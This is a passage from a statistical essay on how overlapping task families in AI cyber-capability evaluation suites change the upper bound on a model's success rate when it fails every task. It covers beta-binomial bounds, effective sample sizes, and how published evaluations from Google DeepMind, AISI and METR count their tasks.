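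MMLU-Pro shows how large that effect might be. Sha and Zhao measured a ratio of 6.8 with 47 models from one source and 20.8 with 118 models from another. The correction for panel size predicts a rise only to about 7.4, so most of the difference must come from which models were in the panel or how the two sources ran the test. Sha and Zhao, however, consider the increase consistent with larger panels revealing more dimensions.

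#### The fall on SWE-bench Verified

Sha and Zhao also sorted the SWE-bench Verified agents by submission date. The participation ratio fell by 28% as the average solve rate rose from 25% to 66%. A figure caption in the same paper gives a fall of 17%, for agents whose solve rate rose from 40% to 64%.

The ratio fell partly because, as agents improved, there were more tasks that nearly all of them passed, and such tasks have almost no influence on a ratio calculated from covariances. To test this explanation, Sha and Zhao selected the 70 tasks whose variance changed by less than 20% between the early and late agents. On those tasks, the ratio varied between 13.6 and 18.2 with no trend.

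This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that the overlap between the other 430 tasks stayed the same. The 70 tasks seem unusual, since their ratio is about twice the 7.9 for the whole benchmark. A task's variance can also stay the same while its pass rate changes. If 30% of early agents and 70% of late agents solve a task, its variance is 0.21 in both periods.

The agents had also become more alike. The average correlation between two agents' results rose from 0.43 to 0.55. When Sha and Zhao added one random early agent to the late group, the ratio rose in 86% of trials.

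The panel's ability seems to matter even after removing the effect of variance. Sha and Zhao sorted 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by overall score and calculated the ratio for groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The fall remained after they gave all six benchmark scores the same variance within each group. An evaluator testing a leading model would therefore get quite different numbers from a panel of leading models and a panel of slightly weaker ones.

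The effective number of independent tasks in a very hard suite can change sharply when stronger models arrive, because a task affects the number only once some models solve it. Results from older models therefore can't show how many independent tasks there are among those that only newer models can solve.

### Partial progress

Evaluators can get more information from an unsolved task by scoring its steps. Cybench allows this by splitting its security puzzles into subtasks. In *Multi-step SWE*, the share of steps that models passed fell from 40.7% to 27.8% as the tasks went on, and most of the tasks were never completed. These partial scores vary between models, so evaluators can correlate them even when every model fails the full task.

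Partial scores on unsolved tasks, however, measure only the steps that models pass, not the ones that stop them. Suppose two puzzles both begin with unpacking a file, after which one requires breaking a cipher and the other requires corrupting a program's memory. Some models can unpack the file and others can't, but none can do the rest. The partial scores correlate perfectly, although the steps that stop the models are unrelated. Conversely, two puzzles that begin differently but end with the same cipher can have uncorrelated partial scores, although the same step stops the models in both.

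Steps within a task also shouldn't count as separate tasks, because their outcomes can be correlated. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between AI agents that use computers, scores each task with several automatic checks. For most of the 15 models it covers, tasks with no failed checks or at least four were more common than they would be if checks failed independently, and tasks with one to three failed checks were less common. Giving each task one partial score, as exam writers do with testlets (groups of related questions), avoids overstating the evidence.

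### Hints and easier versions

An evaluator can also retest the model itself with the suspected obstacle removed. The earlier formula for ρ used s, the proportion of families in which a model can do the shared step, and a, its chance of finishing each task after that. If a model fails nearly every task because it can't do the shared step, s is close to 0 and ρ is close to a. The evaluator can estimate a by giving the model the shared step as a hint and measuring the proportion of tasks it then finishes.

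| Tasks finished with the hint (a) | Approximate ρ | Effective number of the 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 22.2 |

If the model finishes most tasks once it has the hint, the shared step was the main obstacle, and each family counts as little more than one task. If it still fails most of them, the rest of the work would have caused many of the failures even without the shared step.

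This method uses the tested model's own results, so it doesn't depend on a panel, but it assumes that the hint supplies the shared step and nothing else. A written hint that also describes how to finish the task would make a, and therefore ρ, too high. If the model fails everything even with the hint, the formula gives a ρ close to 0 and suggests 40 independent tasks, even though another shared obstacle, such as a tight token budget, could be causing all the failures.

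CyberGym's four difficulty levels work in a similar way, since each easier level adds information about the flaw. A model that fails when it has only the code but succeeds with a written description of the flaw probably can't find the flaw without help. Because each description is specific to one flaw, success with it shows which stage stopped the model, but not whether the flaws are hard to find for the same reason.

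Easier versions of the tasks can give results that vary enough to correlate, but the correlations may not hold for the unsolved tasks. In the Evolve-CTF experiment, for example, obfuscation created a shared obstacle that could not be seen in results on the original puzzles.

### Families declared by the designers

Suite designers can list task families without any results, so their lists also cover tasks that no model solves. How useful a list is depends on what the families share. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the eight subject areas of Humanity's Last Exam matter to the pattern of results. The subjects explained 3.5% of the variation in the main components of the results, compared with an average of 3.1% in simulations with a single general ability and no subject differences, so the subject labels added almost nothing. The simulations also showed that the method would have detected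 clearly separate abilities, though it could have missed small differences.

That finding covers only the questions that at least one model answered correctly. The results can't show whether the 85 unsolved questions fall into groups by subject, by a missing reasoning skill or by errors in the questions.

For unsolved tasks, the designers' knowledge of the solutions is therefore the most direct evidence of overlap. A designer who knows that five puzzles need the same exploit has good reason to group them in one family, whatever the panel's results. Designers can still miss obstacles shared by tasks in different families, as with the obfuscated puzzles. Hints are one of the few ways to look for such obstacles before any model has solved the tasks.

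## What overlap does to a claim based on failing every task

When a model fails all 40 capture-the-flag tasks, the zero-success bound is 7.2% if the tasks are independent and 31.2% if they count as only 8. An effective number seems to offer a figure in between. The evaluator would use it as n in the formula

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At a ρ of 0.5, the family formula gives 13.3 independent tasks, and the bound is 20.1%.

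Survey statisticians use a similar method when an outcome is rare. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, adapted the exact binomial interval by using the effective sample size, so that it could be applied to surveys with few positive cases, such as people with HIV. The CDC, the US public health agency, calls the approach "generally conservative", meaning that its 95% intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time. The 20.1% bound is also conservative, and a direct calculation shows by how much.

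### Calculating the bound directly

The direct calculation requires the probability that a model with an average success rate p fails all 40 tasks. This is usually calculated with a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1), and results within a family are independent given that rate. The average p and the within-family correlation ρ determine the beta distribution.

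Write f for the average failure rate, 1 − p, and κ for 1/ρ − 1. The first task in a family fails with probability f. After j failures in the family, the next task fails with probability

(κf + j) / (κ + j).

This probability rises with each failure, because each one makes it more likely that the family is hard for the model. For the capture-the-flag suite at a ρ of 0.5, the steps are:

1. κ is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, so the five failure probabilities are f, (f + 1)/2, (f + 2)/3, (f + 3)/4 and (f + 4)/5.
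2. The probability of failing a whole family is their product, f(f + 1)(f + 2)(f + 3)(f + 4)/120.
3. The 8 families are independent, so the probability of 40 failures is that product raised to the 8th power.
4. The bound is where this reaches 5%, so the product for one family must be 0.05^(1/8) = 0.6877.
5. Trying values of f gives 0.8445, since 0.8445 × 0.9222 × 0.9482 × 0.9611 × 0.9689 = 0.6877.

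The bound is therefore 1 − 0.8445, or 15.6%. As a check, a success rate of 15% gives a 5.6% chance of 40 failures, and a rate of 16% gives a 4.6% chance.

A suite of ln(0.05)/ln(0.8445) = 17.7 independent tasks would give the same bound. Each family of five therefore counts as 2.2 independent tasks, compared with 1.67 under the family formula.

### Why the family formula gives a different answer

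The family formula gives the number of independent tasks whose average score would have the same variance as the suite's. Two suites with the same average and variance can still differ in their chance of a score of exactly zero. For example, a model with a 20.1% success rate would fail all of the equivalent 13.3 independent tasks 5% of the time, but in the beta-binomial model it would fail all 40 correlated tasks only 1.9% of the time.

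The larger suite allows more scores just above zero. One pass in 13.3 tasks is a score of 7.5%, but in the suite of 40 the model can also score 2.5%, which happens 3.3% of the time, or 5%, which happens 4.5% of the time.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) makes the same distinction for repeated attempts at one problem, treated as a cluster. It shows that the effective number is exact for the share of attempts that succeed, but the chance of at least one success depends on the whole distribution of success rates. It also proves that, for a given average success rate, correlation can only lower that chance, so overlap never makes 40 failures stronger evidence than 40 independent failures.

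Plant scientists faced this problem before AI evaluators did, because they often inspect clusters of plants and find no disease. Madden (1996), in *Plant-Disease Incidence*, studied confidence intervals for that case. Madden and Hughes (1999) then defined an effective size by matching the chance of zero diseased leaves on a plant, instead of the variance. They report that it generally falls between the survey statisticians' effective sample size and the actual number of leaves. The 17.7 above is an effective size of this kind, and it falls between 13.3 and 40.

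In the measurements reported in *Incidence, Spatial Pattern and Temporal Progress of Fusarium Wilt of Bananas*, a block of 4 banana plants counted as 2.8 independent plants and a block of 36 as only 13.7.

### How the bound depends on ρ and on the distribution

The beta distribution is a convenient choice, but a suite's family success rates may not follow it. Other distributions with the same ρ give higher or lower bounds, and the last column shows the lowest and highest possible.

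| ρ | Family formula's number used as n | Beta-binomial model | Independent tasks giving the beta-binomial bound | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 40 | 7.2% |
| 0.2 | 12.6% | 10.2% | 27.9 | 8.6–11.0% |
| 0.5 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 17.7 | 12.0–18.8% |
| 0.8 | 27.0% | 23.5% | 11.2 | 19.4–26.7% |
| 1 | 31.2% | 31.2% | 8 | 31.2% |

The bound is highest when a model has no chance in some families and the same chance on every task in the others, as in the earlier example of a decisive step that the model can do only in some families. At a ρ of 0.5, a model might have a 59% chance on each task in 32% of families and no chance elsewhere. It would pass 18.8% of tasks overall and still fail every task in this suite 5% of the time, mostly because all 8 families happened to be ones it can't do.

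The lowest bound occurs when the model always solves a few families and has the same small chance on every task in the other families. The model would then probably pass at least one task, either because the suite includes a family it always solves or because it passes a task in another family by chance.

For this suite, the bound depends more on ρ than on the shape of the distribution. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 more than doubles the beta-binomial bound, while changing the distribution at a ρ of 0.5 moves the bound by a few points in either direction.

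The assumed distribution of success rates across families matters much more when families are large. Suppose each of the 8 families has 50 variants, 400 tasks in total, and ρ is still 0.5. If the model fails them all, the beta-binomial bound falls to 8.2%, but the highest bound for any distribution stays at 18.5%. The beta distribution gives nearly every family some small success rate, so 50 attempts would often produce a pass. If the model has no chance in some families, extra variants there add no information.

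The family formula's number gives 17.4% for this larger suite, which is below 18.5%. The shortcut is therefore not always conservative.

Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, use a beta-binomial model of how accuracy varies across MMLU subjects. They note that their error bounds can become uninformative when success rates cluster around several separate levels. Skills that a model either has or lacks would produce that pattern.

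### Choosing a value for ρ

Forty failures can't show which row of the table applies, because a model with a true success rate of zero would fail all 40 tasks whatever the value of ρ.

Software may still return an estimate of ρ. Bay and Yearick warn that the standard estimate can be small or negative when a benchmark has many problems that a model never solves, and they advise setting negative estimates to zero. If a model fails every task, setting ρ to zero would give the least cautious bound in the table, 7.2%.

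When a survey finds no cases, the effective sample size is undefined, so analysts should use the actual sample size, according to *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017). For a model that fails all 40 tasks, this rule gives an upper limit of 8.8% from the exact two-sided 95% interval.

Under the rule's safeguards, a statistician has to review any estimate of zero before publication, and the interval can be at most 5 percentage points wide, which takes at least 72 observations. The centre also sends estimates with fewer than 8 degrees of freedom for review. A simple survey with 8 clusters has 7, so the capture-the-flag result would need a justified exception to be published.

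An evaluator can look for a plausible ρ in other results:

- **Repeated attempts at one problem.** Their correlation is a rough ceiling for ρ. Bay and Yearick estimated it for two Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks and got values from 0.41 to 0.61.
- **The Evolve-CTF experiment.** If its 1,040 attempts per version were worth only about 235 because the five runs of each model on each puzzle tended to agree, the correlation between those runs was about 0.86.
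- **A stronger model, or the same model with a hint.** Earlier sections explain both methods.

These values come from models that pass many tasks, but the bound concerns models that pass few. *Malaria prevalence metrics in low- and middle-income countries* covers 20 surveys in nine countries, and its results show less variation between clusters where prevalence is low. In a second 1999 paper, Madden and Hughes allow for this by predicting ρ from how common a disease is. Bay and Yearick's highest value, 0.61, also comes from the model that solved about half of its problems, though four estimates are too few to establish a pattern.

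ρ may be only modestly lower for a weaker model. If results depend on an underlying, normally distributed level of performance, a ρ of 0.5 for a model that passes half of its tasks corresponds to about 0.44 for one that passes 15%. Using the stronger model's value would then slightly overstate the bound.

None of this identifies one correct value. A range from 0.2 to 0.8 gives beta-binomial bounds from 10% to 24%, and an evaluator can report the whole range and explain the choice of endpoints.

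### Whether counting families is too cautious

Counting five variants of a puzzle as one task may seem absurd, because models often pass one variant and fail another. The bound of 31.2% is calculated as if this never happens.

That criticism is right for most families. If ρ is 0.5, the bound is at most 18.8% under any distribution. An evaluator with evidence that ρ is well below 1 should use that evidence, because a bound that is too high may lead a developer to add costly safeguards to a model that doesn't need them.

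Counting every task as independent causes a larger error, though. A model with a true success rate of 15% would fail all 40 tasks only 0.15% of the time if they were independent, so assuming independence nearly rules out that rate. With families of five and a ρ of 0.5, the beta-binomial model puts the chance at 5.6%, about 37 times higher.

The bound could be higher than 31.2%, because the 8 families may share obstacles. If they formed four pairs, and each pair had its own obstacle that decided every result in it, there would be only four independent results and the bound would be 52.7%.

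Some of the disagreement may come from people making different claims, since the 7.2% bound is still valid for the 40 tasks themselves.

### Kinds of task that the suite omits

A more serious objection is that all these bounds treat the suite's families as a random sample from the target population. If the suite's makers left out whole kinds of task, no effective number can account for them.

Suppose the suite's families represent 80% of the puzzles in the target population, and the other 20% all involve attacks on wireless networks, which the suite doesn't test. A model that always succeeds at wireless attacks would have an overall success rate of 32% if its rate on the other puzzles were at the beta-binomial bound of 15.6%. Counting all 40 tasks as independent would lower the overall rate only to 26%, and adding more tasks of the existing kinds could not bring it below 20%.

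The objection is correct, and it limits what any zero-success bound can support. Correcting for overlap still matters, because the bound on the kinds of puzzle the suite tests depends on it. But an evaluator with a fixed budget may gain more from adding one family of puzzles of an untested kind than from any refinement of the estimate of ρ.

Evaluators can't tell from the results whether the suite omits a skill that the claim covers. They have to compare the suite with a list of those skills, ideally one written by people who didn't build the suite.

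### How published evaluations count their tasks

Google DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model released around the start of 2025, on 50 new security challenges. The model solved 12 of them, including 6 of the 8 easy ones and 4 of the 28 medium ones, but none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%), and the evaluators concluded that it lacked the skills needed for real-world operations.

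The evaluators counted challenges and attempts separately, so readers can avoid mistaking 1,270 attempts for 1,270 challenges. They called the challenges unique and said the suite covers reconnaissance, operational security, exploiting vulnerabilities and developing malware. These descriptions don't show whether two hard challenges need the same technique. If the 12 hard challenges are independent, the model's failure on all of them puts an upper bound of 22.1% on its success rate for similar challenges. If they behave like four groups, one for each area, the bound is 52.7%. The conclusion about real-world operations also rests on the medium challenges, most of which the model failed.

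The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a suite of narrow security tasks and a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. AISI treats comparisons based on the ranges as weaker evidence because there are only a few of them. It also notes that when a model stalls at a step, the record doesn't show whether the model lacked the security skill for that step or the ability to plan and persist over a long task.

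Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes two of these ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The steps shouldn't count as separate tasks. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled on the corporate network after about step 11, and scoring each step would count that one stall as about 21 failures.

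No model had completed the industrial range until Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If a model fails all 10 attempts at one range, the 95% upper bound on its success rate at that range is 26%. Even if it fails two independent ranges, the upper bound on the share of other such ranges it could complete is 78%.

METR's autonomy suite is the clearest about shared structure because METR declares its task families. If a model failed every task in a suite of that size, with about 230 tasks in 80 families, the upper bound on its success rate would be 1.3% when calculated from tasks and 3.7% when calculated from families.

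### Building and reporting a suite

Failing every task can support a claim that the success rate is below some value, but it can't prove that the rate is zero, as *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) points out. Suite designers therefore have to decide which rate would matter before deciding how many tasks to write.

The table shows what a suite needs when ρ is 0.5 for failure on every task to support a claim of "below 5% on new families" with 95% confidence. The cautious column uses the distribution that gives the highest bound.

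| Tasks per family | Families (tasks) needed, beta-binomial | Families (tasks) needed, cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 (59) | 59 (59) |
| 2 | 40 (80) | 40 (80) |
| 5 | 26 (130) | 31 (155) |
| 10 | 21 (210) | 30 (300) |

Increasing the tasks per family from 5 to 10 reduces the number of families needed by only one in the cautious column and nearly doubles the number of tasks. Small families are a good compromise, because a second or third variant also lets evaluators estimate ρ from models that pass some tasks. With one task per family, they can't estimate ρ, but they don't need it.

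Designers should assign tasks to families before anyone runs a model, so that results can't influence the grouping. The labels should record the template, the codebase and the decisive step separately, and every task should come with a known solution.

It also helps to run stronger or older models on the same tasks and publish the result of every attempt. Organisations that test many systems already have much of this data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, draws on research covering more than 30 systems, although not all of it concerns security. If AISI published within-family correlations for its suites, other evaluators would have a better starting point than mathematics benchmarks.

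A report on the capture-the-flag result could then read as follows:

> The model failed all 40 tasks, with one attempt at each. The tasks form 8 families of 5, grouped by solution method. The 95% upper bound on the model's average success rate on these 40 tasks is 7%. Under a beta-binomial model, the bound for new families of the same kinds is 10% if the within-family correlation is 0.2, 16% if it is 0.5 and 31% if it is 1. The suite contains no wireless or hardware tasks, and all attempts used the same scaffold with a limit of 200,000 tokens.

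The report should also give the date and the model version, because the bound doesn't carry over to later models. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two models it tested later substantially exceeded that trend.
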